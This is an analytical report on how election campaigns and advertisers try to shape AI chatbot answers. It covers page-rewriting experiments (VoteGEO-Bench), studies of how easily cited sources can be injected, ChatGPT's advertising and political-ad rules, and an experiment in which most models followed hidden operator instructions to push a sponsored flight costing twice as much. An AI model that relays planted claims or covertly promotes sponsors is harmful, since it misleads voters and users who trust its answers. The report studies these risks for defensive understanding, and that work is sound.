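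The British research group Demos found more serious mistakes before Scotland's parliamentary election in May. It asked several AI services about three real constituencies, and 34% of the answers contained misinformation. The services invented candidates and financial scandals, gave wrong election dates and falsely told people that they needed identification to vote.

Anchor Change reports an even higher figure from Forum AI, which had experts judge more than 12,500 answers from four chatbots and found a material flaw in 90% of them. But Forum AI counted partisan slant and citations of foreign state media as flaws, not only factual errors, so its 90% can't be compared with Demos's 34% or States United's zero. Anchor Change is written by one of Forum AI's experts.

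A false scandal in an AI answer therefore isn't proof that an opponent planted it. Chatbots can also become more accurate without any campaign trying to improve their answers, as they did on States United's questions within a few months. A candidate who edited a website during that period might have credited the edit for an improvement that would have happened anyway.

### Ordinary publishing and bought influence

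Much of this work is hard to object to. A voter who asks about Lloyd is better off if Lloyd has explained his views clearly on his website, and a transit board candidate who gets his opponents listed is helping the public. Some of the best opportunities are free. Chatbots constantly cited the candidate statements page on the California secretary of state's website, but only one of the four candidates for governor whom the monitors tracked had submitted a statement.

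Chatbot answers aren't neutral even when candidates don't try to change them. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the New York Times that chatbots probably favour candidates who appear more in the local press and on social media, since their views are easier to find. Cheap help with a website could reduce that advantage, which is Run for Something's argument for CampSight. Lloyd called the tool very affordable for a candidate like him.

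Helping one little-known candidate can hurt another. Lakins was also running for a seat in the state legislature, and the chatbot had recommended her because of her work on an issue that Lloyd cared about too. If his edit did change the recommendation, it took an advantage from her, and nothing suggests that he was the better choice for a small-business owner. CampSight comes from a progressive group, and NOTUS found no similar product from right-leaning organisations. If every candidate gets the same help, much of the gain may disappear, as it did when researchers gave the same edits to many competing pages.

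More expensive services raise a stronger objection. Most candidates for a state legislature could not come close to affording $50,000 a month, and part of that fee would buy placements on other people's websites. A reader who sees an article about Minogue on a respected site might reasonably take it for independent coverage. An AI answer could make this worse by citing the site without mentioning the payment, even if the article itself was clearly labelled. Reddit, where both Visigent and CampSight recommended posting, presents a similar problem. Lloyd could start a thread under his own name, or a campaign could have its staff pose as enthusiastic neighbours, and a chatbot might summarise both threads as local opinion.

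## Two measurements of how open election answers are to outside influence

The vendors who worked for candidates in 2026 mostly chose their own questions and counted their own successes. Two research teams were more systematic that year. *VoteGEO-Bench* (Zhang and Xiao, 2026) tested how much an AI answer changes when someone rewrites one of the pages it draws on. Mochizuki and Noguchi recorded whose pages AI services cite when people ask about political parties, and judged how hard it would be for an outsider to publish there. Both teams found openings for outside influence, but they disagree about whether a party's own website is one.

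### The questions and pages in VoteGEO-Bench

Zhang and Xiao, of the National University of Singapore, used material from the 2024 US presidential election and the 2026 election to Japan's House of Representatives. The American questions came from *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), an MIT-led project whose researchers also saved Google's results almost every day. For the rewriting test, Zhang and Xiao chose 109 questions that evaluate or compare candidates, such as which one voters trusted most on the economy, and took each question from seven random days. All 25 Japanese questions asked which party to vote for, and 24 also stated a view, such as support for higher defence spending.

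Zhang and Xiao then collected the pages that had appeared for each question, using archived copies from around the same date where possible. An American question had about 9 usable pages and a Japanese one about 63. The models had to answer from these fixed sets without searching the web.

The researchers chose a party to promote, picked a random page that mentioned it, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the page. Then GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the question twice, once with the original page and once with the rewritten one. In the American tests they promoted the Democrats, though promoting the Republicans instead gave the same overall pattern. In Japan they sorted 11 parties into larger, middle and smaller groups by vote share and promoted one from each. They ran everything three times, on 2,939 combinations of question, day and model.

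They also measured the ordinary variation between answers with a placebo, another answer written from the unaltered pages. Its average effect ranged from a fall of 1.40 percentage points to a rise of 0.87, depending on the model, so a gain of about one point for one model could easily be noise.

The 11 ways of rewriting a page fall into four groups.

| Group | Rewrites | What changes |
|---|---|---|
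| Structure | Content Improvement, LLMs.txt | Clearer sections and order, or a layout for AI systems with key facts and reasons to cite the page |
| Evidence | Quotes, Statistics, Authoritative | Added quotations, figures or references to respected sources |
| Style | Fluency, Simple Language, Technical Terms, Unique Words | Wording only |
| Argumentation | Comparative Distinction, Refutational | More emphasis on what sets one option apart, or opposing arguments followed by rebuttals |

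Zhang and Xiao took the first three groups from earlier GEO experiments. They added the argumentation group themselves, drawing on research into political persuasion.

### Three ways to measure exposure

Earlier GEO researchers measured how much of an answer came from a particular page. Zhang and Xiao used three measures of exposure, meaning how much of an answer is about a particular party. Mention coverage is the percentage of answers that mention the party. Share of voice is the party's share of the words about parties. Win rate is the percentage of answers in which the party gets more words than any other, with ties split.

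To calculate share of voice, the researchers divide the words in each sentence equally among the parties it mentions. They ignore sentences that mention no party. Suppose an answer contains a 20-word sentence about party A, a 30-word sentence about A and B, and a 10-word sentence about B. Party A gets 20 words plus half of 30, or 35 of the 60 words (58%). Party B gets the other 25 (42%), so A wins.

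If a rewritten page adds another 20-word sentence about B to the answer, B has 45 of the 80 words, or 56%, and wins instead. Mention coverage stays the same because the answer already mentioned both parties.

None of the three measures distinguishes praise from criticism. If the 20-word sentence about A accuses its leader of fraud, A still has 58%. Zhang and Xiao justify counting all mentions by citing psychological research in which people found claims, even false ones, more believable after seeing them repeatedly. That is a good reason to worry about planted claims, but repetition could also make an accusation more believable, so not every mention helps a party.

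The Democrats started with a 54.4% share of voice in the American tests, but the questions covered two Democrats, Joe Biden and Kamala Harris, and only one Republican. A high share of voice therefore isn't evidence of bias.

### What rewriting one page achieved

Rewriting a page rarely helped the chosen party unless the instructions named that party. A typical product page is about one product, so improving the page tends to promote it. But 92% of the American pages mentioned both major parties, and an instruction only to improve such a page doesn't specify which one to help. Among Japanese pages that GPT-4o-mini rewrote in the Comparative Distinction style without a named party, about a quarter strengthened a rival, and a quarter no longer mentioned the chosen party.

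The researchers compared 36 combinations of rewrite group, model and measure. Exposure rose significantly in 24 of them when the instructions named the party, but in only one when they did not. A stricter analysis in an appendix accounts for repeated questions, since asking the same question on several days does not give fully independent evidence, and for the likelihood that some of 36 tests will look significant by chance. After this correction, 18 results remained significant with a named party and none without one.

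This table shows the average change in share of voice, in percentage points, when the instructions named the party.

| | US Democrats | Larger Japanese parties | Middle parties | Smaller parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share before rewriting | 54.41% | 12.03% | 10.10% | 3.73% |
| Structure | +1.54 | +1.15 | +0.74 | +0.83 |
| Argumentation | +1.29 | +1.04 | +0.69 | +0.46 |
| Evidence | +1.09 | +0.35 | +0.28 | +0.20 |
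| Style | +0.83 | +0.09 | +0.01 | 0.00 |

These effects are small. In an answer with 200 words about the parties, the largest gain in the table is about three words.

The same gain means more to a party that chatbots rarely mention. Structural rewrites raised mention coverage by 4.28 points for the larger Japanese parties and 4.12 points for the smaller ones. Since the larger parties started at 72.41% and the smaller ones at 28.55%, the relative increases were 5.9% and 14.4%. The smaller parties' win rate rose by about half, from 2.34% to 3.54%, but this was an increase from only about 15 answers in 650 to about 23.

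Content Improvement and Comparative Distinction performed best overall, with average ranks of 2.61 and 2.67 among the 11 rewrites. But their effects depended heavily on the model. Comparative Distinction raised the larger Japanese parties' share of voice by 5.15 points with GPT-4o-mini, 0.69 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 0.06 with GPT-5-mini. GPT-4o-mini had also rewritten the pages, and it may respond unusually well to its own writing.

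Adding quotations and statistics worked less well here than in the first GEO experiment, partly because the two teams measured different things. A new statistic can give a page more space in an answer without adding any text about a party.

The results show how sensitive answers are to the text of a page, but a campaign would find it hard to get the same gains. The researchers picked pages at random, and most of the American pages came from the press, government agencies and other institutions. A campaign can't rewrite a New York Times article, for example. The researchers also didn't check whether the rewritten pages were still true.

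The fixed sets of pages also leave out retrieval, and rewriting a page can make it more or less likely to be retrieved. Zhang and Xiao had a good reason to avoid a live test, since they would have had to publish altered political pages that real voters might read. With retrieval included, the effect could be smaller or larger. The Japanese sets, for example, combined pages that AI systems had cited to many different simulated users. An ordinary answer would probably draw on fewer than 63 pages, so each might matter more.

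### The effect of a voter's stated party

Zhang and Xiao also put a short description of the user before each American question. Telling the model which party the user supported changed the answers more than rewriting a page did. The table shows the Democrats' share of voice for each kind of user, and the gain from a Comparative Distinction rewrite when the user was a Democrat.

| Model | User is a Democrat | User is a Republican | Difference | Gain from rewriting one page |
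|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.1% | 49.5% | 11.6 points | 2.20 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.3% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 1.76 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.8% | 54.8% | 3.0 points | 2.16 points |

Race and gender had less effect, changing the Democrats' share by −0.8 to +2.5 points. The gains from rewriting were similar for every type of user.

Most people don't state their party when they ask a question, so the researchers also tested indirect clues. They built profiles from questionnaires completed by 2,306 Americans for the *Nature* study of persuasive chatbots. One profile described a religious voter who was very interested in politics and cared little about candidates' personalities, which mostly fitted people who preferred Donald Trump. The difference between this profile and a left-leaning one was zero with GPT-4o-mini, 0.8 points with GPT-5-mini and 1.0 with Gemini. The large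 differences in the table therefore depended mainly on the user naming a party.

### Who publishes the pages that AI services cite

In May 2026, Mochizuki and Noguchi asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash about the positions of five American and eight Japanese parties. They left web search on and did not alter any pages. They asked 33 questions about each party, on 11 topics, and repeated them for three simulated users: a neutral person who knew nothing about politics, a well-informed progressive and a well-informed conservative. This produced 3,861 answers.

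The researchers sorted the cited pages by what they call the content-injection barrier, or how hard it would be to publish material under each publisher's authority.

| Category | Publishers |
|---|---|
| Primary | The party that the question is about |
| Opponent | Rival parties |
| Low barrier | Platforms where users can post freely, and self-owned websites |
| Medium barrier | News organisations and other companies with editors |
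| High barrier | Universities and governments |

Two AI models identified each publisher from its web address and registration records, and the researchers decided the cases in which the models disagreed.

The three services differed greatly in the sources they cited. GPT-5 took 67.2% of its citations for American questions and 83.1% for Japanese ones from the parties' own sites, and at most 0.1% from low-barrier pages. Gemini took the most from low-barrier pages, at 12.9% for American questions and 17.2% for Japanese ones. A claim planted on Reddit would therefore have had a much better chance of being cited by Gemini than by GPT-5. Claude relied mainly on medium-barrier publishers for American questions (59.3%) and on the parties' own sites for Japanese ones (53.7%).

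The percentage of citations that went to a party's own sites also varied by type of party, especially in the United States, as the table shows.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans (in power) | 10.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four opposition parties | 86.8% | 21.3% | 19.8% |

Mochizuki and Noguchi concluded that ruling parties are more exposed to attack, because answers about them rely on sources that are easier to manipulate. Their figures for GPT-5 don't support this well. Only 21.8% of the model's citations about the Republicans came from medium-barrier publishers, and almost none came from low-barrier ones. Roughly two-thirds must have come from rival parties, universities and government sites. A government site would be at least as hard for outsiders to alter as a party's own site.

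Being in power may not be the reason for the difference either. Three of the four American opposition parties (Green, Libertarian and Constitution) get little press coverage, so there are fewer articles about their policies for a search to find. Comparing only the Republicans with the Democrats would have been fairer.

The researchers considered a similar explanation. They counted Google hits for each party's name and found far more for Japan's long-ruling Liberal Democratic Party than for its rivals. They took the US Green Party as a counterexample, because it had 2.19 billion hits, more than either major party, yet AI services still often cited its own sites. However, many countries have a Green Party, so most of those hits may not be about the American one.

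The user's politics made almost no difference to the citations. In the American answers, the connection between the user's profile and the type of publisher cited was 0.020 on a scale from 0 (no connection) to 1 (a perfect connection), compared with 0.328 for the choice of service. This is compatible with the effect of partisanship in VoteGEO-Bench, because Zhang and Xiao gave every simulated voter the same pages, so any differences arose when the model wrote the answer. A Democrat and a Republican might therefore get much the same sources but different text.

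### How much influence a cited page has

Mochizuki and Noguchi also calculated a domination score, which is the proportion of an answer's text that carries a citation to a given type of source. They measured text in characters because Japanese is written without spaces between words. The parties' own sites had more influence than their number of citations suggests. In Japan, their share of the cited text exceeded their share of the citations by 7.0 percentage points for GPT-5, 8.5 for Claude and 13.1 for Gemini.

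The researchers also measured how closely the sentences in each answer matched the meaning of those on the cited pages. In GPT-5's Japanese answers, the party's own sites made up 42.1% of the citations with a weak match and 89.2% of those with a strong match. Low-barrier pages tended to match less closely. A planted page may therefore be cited without its claim appearing in the answer in the form its author wanted. Claude's American answers did not follow this pattern.

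An earlier study by the same group found more citations to easily altered pages. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) collected 4,200 answers to 280 political questions, and about 30% of the citations were to low-barrier sources. AI companies may have become more selective about sources since then, but the later study also used different questions and a newer version of Gemini, so the two results don't establish a trend.

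In the 2026 study, the researchers say they measured only potential openings, and nobody carried out an attack. Their categories are also broad. A national newspaper and a small trade site that sells article placements could both count as medium-barrier, though a campaign would find it much easier to get its text onto the trade site. By May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had also released successors to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and GPT-4o-mini, used in VoteGEO-Bench, is older still. Since the results varied so much between models, the percentages may not apply to the services people use now.

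Three of the four authors work for QueryLift, a Japanese company that stands to gain from concern about this threat. Compalyze, a company database whose profiles AI compiles from public information, describes QueryLift as a firm with four employees, founded in 2025. The firm monitors what ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tell people about brands, looks for misinformation and poisoning, and produces content for AI systems to cite, so it sells both protection from manipulated answers and a form of GEO. This commercial interest doesn't invalidate the study. The authors published their questions, answers and prompts for others to check, and the finding that GPT-5 almost never cites low-barrier pages does little to promote QueryLift's services.

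### Whether party websites are easy to alter

Zhang and Xiao also examined the citations in the original Japanese answers from two GPT models and two versions of Grok. They ranked publishers by how much it would cost a candidate or party to publish or change something there. The cheapest group, which includes party and candidate websites, supplied between 24.8% and 44.3% of citations, depending on the system. User-generated content supplied up to 22.2%, the press between 46.4% and 60.9%, and independent institutions at most 3.0%.

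Both teams therefore found that AI services often cite party websites, but they drew opposite conclusions. Suppose an answer about Japan's Liberal Democrats cites six pages from the party's website, three from newspapers and one from Reddit. Zhang and Xiao would classify the party and Reddit pages, seven of the ten, as sources that make an answer easy to influence. Mochizuki and Noguchi would classify only the Reddit page as having a low barrier, and would treat the six party pages as a sign that the answer is well protected.

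As Zhang and Xiao point out, the party can rewrite all six pages whenever it likes without persuading an editor, but Mochizuki and Noguchi correctly note that nobody else can do so without breaking into the site. If an AI company made its system cite more party websites, its answers would be less exposed to planted pages but more exposed to the parties' own spin.

Each classification also suits its study's questions. Mochizuki and Noguchi asked what a party's position was, and the party is the best authority on that. They acknowledge that organisations may show only their good side, and that answers sometimes need independent sources too. Zhang and Xiao's data for Japan came from researchers' simulations of people asking for voting advice, and a party's website is a poor authority on whether to vote for that party.

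The Conservatives' 2019 website about Labour's manifesto shows why it matters who owns a page, as well as how easily the owner can change it. Zhang and Xiao would presumably group it with Labour's real site, because a party controlled each. Mochizuki and Noguchi's opponent category would separate the two if someone had correctly identified the owner.

How long an edit stays useful depends on the topic. In Zhang and Xiao's Japanese sample, 8.8% of the pages cited on social insurance appeared every day, compared with only 2.7% for amending the constitution, which was more tied to events. For American questions about recent news stories, no page appeared in Google's results on all seven dates checked. A party could edit its page on social insurance once and benefit for days, but on a fast-moving story it would have to keep publishing.

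### How answers change without any optimisation

Answers to election questions change even if nobody edits a page. Cen and colleagues put about 12,600 versions of 573 election questions to 12 models almost daily from 23 July to 12 November 2024. This produced more than 16 million answers (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*).

Eight of the models had no internet access, so they could not have searched for anything a campaign published during those months. The researchers also used the setting that should make a model's answers most consistent. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how far it was from that model's average answer to the same question.

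The answers still varied from day to day. When asked about recent stories that might affect the election, Gemini 1.0 Pro once emphasised Joe Biden's poor approval ratings and the investigation into his son. Later, it listed classified documents, Biden's age and the economy. Cen and colleagues could not explain this kind of variation.

The answers also shifted suddenly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October, and the shifts lasted. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o around 2 October, which explains that model's change. Nobody has explained the September shifts. Several Claude and GPT models changed on 3 September, including a Claude model that the researchers had fixed to one dated version. A campaign that had edited its website the day before could easily have attributed the change to the edit. Most of the changes were mild. On 25 September, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet added to an answer about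 voters' incomes that poorer voters may lean Democratic and richer ones Republican.

Some shifts in the data came from the method. To save money, the researchers cut off long answers, and they think this may have caused a mid-October jump in the results for GPT-4o with web search.

The models' descriptions of candidates changed too. The researchers asked the models which candidate best fitted various adjectives, and compared answers from before and after 5 August, when Harris became the Democratic nominee. Biden's scores fell for almost every adjective. Harris gained most of what he lost on "charismatic" and "compassionate", while Trump gained most of it on "competent" and "trustworthy". Cen and colleagues warn that they can't attribute these changes to the nomination.

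These models are now more than two years old, and MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* lists work on newer reasoning models among the team's plans.

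## Advertising in ChatGPT and other AI answer services

Rewriting a web page usually changes an AI answer only slightly, and a campaign can rarely be sure that its edit caused the change. Paying the company that runs the chatbot might be simpler, just as the Conservatives and the Harris campaign paid Google to appear above the unpaid results. OpenAI has sold advertisements in ChatGPT since February 2026, but its published rules clearly ban political ones, and it says that no advertiser can change an answer. There is much less evidence about how well OpenAI enforces the ban.

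### Who sees the advertisements

OpenAI announced plans in January 2026 to show advertisements in ChatGPT, and began testing them in the United States on 9 February. Fortune (2026) described advertising revenue as hard to resist for a company with such high running costs. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisements may appear on the free plan and on Go, which cost $8 a month at launch, but not on more expensive plans. OpenAI also excludes accounts that it believes belong to people under 18, sometimes based on a prediction of the user's age. Adults on the free plan can turn advertisements off, but they then get fewer messages and lose some features.

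ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a paper about sponsored recommendations, notes that it reportedly reached an annual revenue rate of roughly $100 million after six weeks. On 31 August, OpenAI announced that advertising revenue was coming in at a rate of $1 billion a year (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). That month, the company also extended the advertisements to 31 European countries (*ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026). By 21 October, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

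Lower-income users may see more advertisements in ChatGPT. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an audit by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa, who created 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and races. In more than 127,000 conversations, they collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers. The odds of seeing an advertisement fell by about 2% for each extra $1,000 of median household income associated with an account. A $20,000 difference would lower the odds by about a third, turning a 3% chance into a 2% chance.

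The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out. They could not explain the effect of income, which may have arisen because advertisers targeted particular groups or because the simulated users talked about different things. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, a Brookings Institution article by Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), also discusses who sees the advertisements. If OpenAI ever accepted campaign advertisements and this pattern continued, poorer voters would see more of them.

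### How OpenAI matches an advertisement to a conversation

Search advertisers bid on the words people type. ChatGPT's advertising system uses a language model to work out what a person wants from several turns of conversation, as Osmundson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT chooses advertisements. Software turns the conversation into search queries and lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses both to find possible advertisements. The language model then selects candidates. Filters check whether each one is relevant, fits the advertiser's budget and targeting, and complies with OpenAI's rules. An auction, not the language model, sets the placement and price. A final check can withhold an advertisement that seems inappropriate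 or arrives too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction for the winning advertisement, which appears below the answer.

In an example from OpenAI, someone planning a potluck dinner sees an advertisement for an enchilada kit. If the user allows personalisation, the system can also use past chats and ChatGPT's stored memories about the user to choose advertisements. Advertisers receive the total numbers of views and clicks but not the conversations.

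ChatGPT now ranks ads in a similar way to Google, by combining relevance with the advertiser's bid. In its launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it would show the most relevant ad first when several advertisers competed, and did not mention bids.

### Answer independence

OpenAI's rule on answer independence is that "Ads do not influence answers." The company says it runs its advertising services, models and code separately from the system that writes replies. The advertising system uses the conversation, but the chat model cannot see the advertisement by default. A user can choose to share an advertisement with ChatGPT and ask about it, and later chats may refer back to that discussion if the user's settings allow it.

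If the system works as OpenAI describes, an advertiser's bid has no obvious way to alter the answer above the advertisement. Outsiders have confirmed only part of that description. Lurie and her colleagues found that advertisements were clearly separate from the answer's text, but this doesn't show whether the text would have been different without advertising.

A researcher could test that by repeatedly asking ChatGPT the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements, then comparing how often the answers recommended advertisers and their rivals. But if OpenAI favoured advertisers in everyone's answers, the two sets of answers would look the same.

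Some critics expect such a bias to develop. *Advertising Will Change AI*, an essay on the website of CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, argues that advertisers are a second group of customers with more money than the users, and that the developer will come to serve them first. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, warns that companies could quietly optimise trusted sources of information for profit. Both are arguments about incentives, not evidence that any answer has changed. They also apply less to elections at present, because a company that sells no ads to political parties has no political advertisers to please.

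The rule covers only advertising. A business can buy an advertisement and also pay a GEO firm to get its name into the answer above it. A political campaign can't buy the advertisement, so GEO is the main way left for it to pay to reach ChatGPT's users. The ban may therefore push some political money towards GEO, which readers find harder to recognise than advertising.

### The two political limits

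OpenAI has a rule about what advertisers may promote and another about the conversations in which advertisements may appear.

The 20 November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* bans advertisements that support or oppose candidates, parties, referendums or public policies, or that encourage or discourage voting. The ban covers the page an advertisement links to as well as its text. Advertising the Conservatives' site about Labour's manifesto would therefore have broken it, and probably also a separate rule against misrepresenting an advertiser's affiliations. Government bodies and affiliated organisations cannot advertise, even to make public service announcements, so Clock Tower X presumably could not have promoted its websites in ChatGPT on Israel's behalf.

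OpenAI's placement rule keeps all advertisements, including non-political ones, away from political conversations, which it defines in two ways. Its help page says that advertisements are not eligible to appear near politics. Its policy page lists "political advocacy, persuasion, campaigning, or mobilization" and adds that a passing reference does not necessarily make a conversation ineligible.

The difference could matter to ordinary voters. Asking ChatGPT to write a speech supporting Dustin Lloyd starts a political conversation by either definition, but a voter who asks which office Lloyd is running for is asking about politics without advocating or campaigning. OpenAI may exclude that conversation too, since it says its list is not exhaustive. The list also includes contentious social issues and armed conflicts, which should cover many questions about abortion, Gaza or Ukraine.

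An advertisement that broke only the placement rule would probably do little political harm, because a grocery company, for example, has no interest in what ChatGPT tells people about Lloyd. The ban on political advertisements protects voters more, because it keeps out the buyers who want to influence them.

### How the health and finance rules loosened

When it launched advertisements in ChatGPT, OpenAI promised that they would not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". It has since relaxed many of its rules on health, finance and law.

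| Date in 2026 | Rules on health, finance and law |
|---|---|
| February | No advertisements near sensitive or regulated topics |
| April | OpenAI stops blocking advertisements by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice |
| July | The policy page sets out which health and financial products approved advertisers may promote, and in which countries |
| August | Licensed professionals may advertise legal services in the United States |

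OpenAI still keeps advertisements away from conversations about someone's serious illness or financial hardship, and it approves health and financial advertisers case by case. But it made the April change only two months after its promise, and did not correct the original announcement. The old wording was still there in August, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. OpenAI did not allow advertisements for legal services when that article appeared, but this changed within weeks.

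Both political limits stayed in place throughout. The policy page's list of changes includes no relaxation of the ban, and OpenAI kept the ban through the midterm elections, when American campaigns would have had the most reason to buy ads.

The health and finance changes are good evidence that OpenAI will revise a promise when it sees a commercial reason to, but weaker evidence that it will do the same for politics. OpenAI can ask a dentist or lender for a licence, but no professional body licenses a candidate's claims. Political advertising also attracts criticism that dental advertising does not.

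OpenAI has reason to look for more revenue. PPC Land (2026) reported that the company's internal advertising target for 2026 was $2.4 billion. If OpenAI had earned money at the August rate since February, it would have made less than $600 million by the end of August. It would then have needed about $450 million a month, more than five times the August rate, to reach the target by the end of the year.

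OpenAI has also had more advertising space than it could fill. According to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*, it brought in two companies whose software places advertisements across many websites. Unused space is a reason to accept more kinds of advertiser, but not to put advertisements in more kinds of conversation, which suggests that commercial pressure would affect the ban on political advertisements before the placement rule. However, the placement rule might be easier to relax, because letting a grocery company advertise below a question about tax policy would cause much less controversy than selling space to a candidate.

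If OpenAI lifted the ban, campaigns would already have much of what they need. The company offers advertisers geographic targeting and custom audiences, which in online advertising are usually lists of people the advertiser already knows. Since May, it has also let businesses buy ads directly through its Ads Manager.

### Whether the political exclusion works

In July, SE Ranking, which sells ad-tracking tools, gave ChatGPT 50,006 commercial prompts in 20 categories. Advertisements appeared for 25.94% of all the prompts and for 28.76% of those in the "News & Politics" category.

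This does not show that OpenAI broke its own rule. Many of the prompts in that category asked about newspaper and newsletter subscriptions, and the leading advertiser was a direct mail company. SE Ranking did not publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how many, if any, concerned an election.

The company also checked whether each advertisement was closer in meaning to its own prompt than to a randomly chosen one. In News & Politics, 54.2% of advertisements were no closer to their own prompt than to the random one, compared with 2.6% for pets. Many advertisements in News & Politics therefore had little to do with the question, so they look like poor matches rather than attempts to reach people interested in a political subject.

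The results that Communicate Online reports from the audit by Lurie and her colleagues concern income, race and types of advertiser, not the political exclusion. But they help show how large a test of that exclusion would need to be. The audit found about 2.8 advertisements per 100 conversations, roughly a ninth of SE Ranking's rate, presumably in part because SE Ranking used only commercial prompts. At the audit's rate, 300 ordinary conversations would produce about eight or nine advertisements. If 300 political conversations produced none, the true rate for such conversations would very probably be below 1%.

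A thorough test would separate several kinds of political conversation, such as a request for a campaign leaflet, a factual question about a candidate and a question about a contested law. OpenAI's two definitions give the same result for the leaflet but perhaps not for the factual question, so the test could also show which definition the company applies.

The ban on political advertisements is harder to check from outside, since a researcher who sees none may have used the wrong prompts or accounts. OpenAI uses automated systems to review most advertisements and the pages they lead to, and sends some to human reviewers. It acknowledges that some forbidden advertisements may get through. An advertisement that names a candidate should be easy to catch, but one for a subscription to a highly partisan newsletter would be more difficult, because the product is a publication and the politics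 may appear only after someone subscribes.

### Google and Anthropic

Google put advertisements in its AI answers before OpenAI did. According to *Just Ask for a Table*, Google extended them to AI summaries on desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries that December. But in January 2026, two days before OpenAI's announcement, Google said it had no current plans for advertisements in its chatbot app, Gemini.

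SE Ranking found advertisements in 2.64% of its healthcare searches on AI Mode, Google's more conversational form of search, compared with 28.69% on ChatGPT. The comparison is rough because the company used different prompts for the two services and collected the results 23 days apart. The Google figure is also based on only 91 advertisements.

Google would only need to extend its existing search business to sell election advertisements next to AI answers, while OpenAI would have to reverse its ban on political advertisements.

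When OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, Anthropic presented its decision to keep Claude ad-free as a matter of trust. Search Engine World's *OpenAI Starts Showing Ads in ChatGPT, a New Frontier for Paid Search* was sceptical and quoted Brin and Page's warning about advertising, which Google went on to sell despite that warning. Excluding ads removes one possible source of bias, but outsiders can still write pages for Claude to retrieve.

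### Promotion inside the answer

Researchers have also tested models that put the promotion in the answer itself. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an experiment in which Wu and colleagues gently steered 23 leading models towards a sponsored flight, as the company operating a chatbot could do. Most of the models recommended the sponsored flight, although it cost about twice as much as the alternative.

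Operators normally give such instructions where users can't see them. The experiment suggests that users can't rely on the model to resist these instructions, and depend on operators not to give them.

*Just Ask for a Table* revisited the experiment and found that a request for a table defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models. The request was about thirty tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). A table may help because it puts the two prices next to each other. The paper also warns that small choices in how researchers set up such tests can cause large differences in the results, so the findings may not apply to every model or wording.

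A slanted recommendation is harder to spot for a candidate than for a flight, because candidates have no price to reveal that one option costs twice as much as another. A table of the candidates' positions might make it harder for a model to leave one of them out, but it would not help if the model described a position unfairly. The flight experiment does not show whether models would promote a candidate as readily, and some might refuse because the subject is political.

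Many people would probably not notice this kind of promotion, since many already mistake labelled search advertisements for unpaid results. A sponsored sentence in the middle of an answer would be harder to pick out than a separate listing. If the whole answer carried a single label, readers would know that someone had paid, but not which claims the payment had affected. Labelling each sponsored sentence would be clearer, but it would not show whether the sponsor had also paid for something to be left out.

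*LLMAdBench* (2026) studies people's preferences about advertisements in AI answers. These preferences can help a company keep its customers, but they are a poor measure of whether an advertising label works, because people may prefer an advertisement they hardly notice. The other work it cites includes an auction designed for advertisements within answers and a method for inserting them, so a company that wanted to sell such advertisements would not have to invent either.

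None of this shows that ChatGPT does it, because the experiments show what models do when researchers instruct them, and the advertisements that Lurie and her colleagues recorded were separate from the answers. In September 2026, however, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let people who click on an advertisement talk to an AI agent sponsored by the business.

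A business could use such an agent to answer questions about a product, and users have at least clicked on an advertisement to reach it. Hackenburg and colleagues ran experiments in which chatbots had instructions to persuade, and a political agent would resemble those chatbots much more closely than an advertising card below an answer does. OpenAI's ban on political advertisements currently prevents a campaign from sponsoring one.

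## Whether advertising law and platform rules cover paid influence on AI answers

OpenAI bans campaigns from buying advertisements in ChatGPT, but not from paying for web pages that ChatGPT may retrieve. Whether voters have a right to know about the payment depends on the country, who receives the money and where the text appears. The table applies the main American and European rules to four things a campaign might do.

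| Act | US federal election rules | EU Regulation 2024/900 |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate rewrites the campaign website | The notice already on the site is enough | No label if the campaign publishes the pages itself |
| A consultant buys an article on a site that chatbots cite | Requires a disclaimer if a campaign committee pays | Requires a label and details of the sponsor |
| A paid worker posts on Reddit or edits Wikipedia without saying so | Unclear | Requires a label from an outside contractor, but perhaps not from campaign staff |
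| A campaign buys an advertisement beside an AI answer | Requires a disclaimer | Requires a label and details of the sponsor |

The American column covers only elections for Congress and the presidency. State law applies to candidates such as Dustin Lloyd in Missouri and Mike Minogue, for whom Visigent wrote its proposal.

### American rules on paid internet communications

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, requires campaign committees to put a disclaimer, such as "Paid for by Harris for President", on their "public communications". Public communications by anyone else need one if they expressly support or oppose a federal candidate or ask for contributions.

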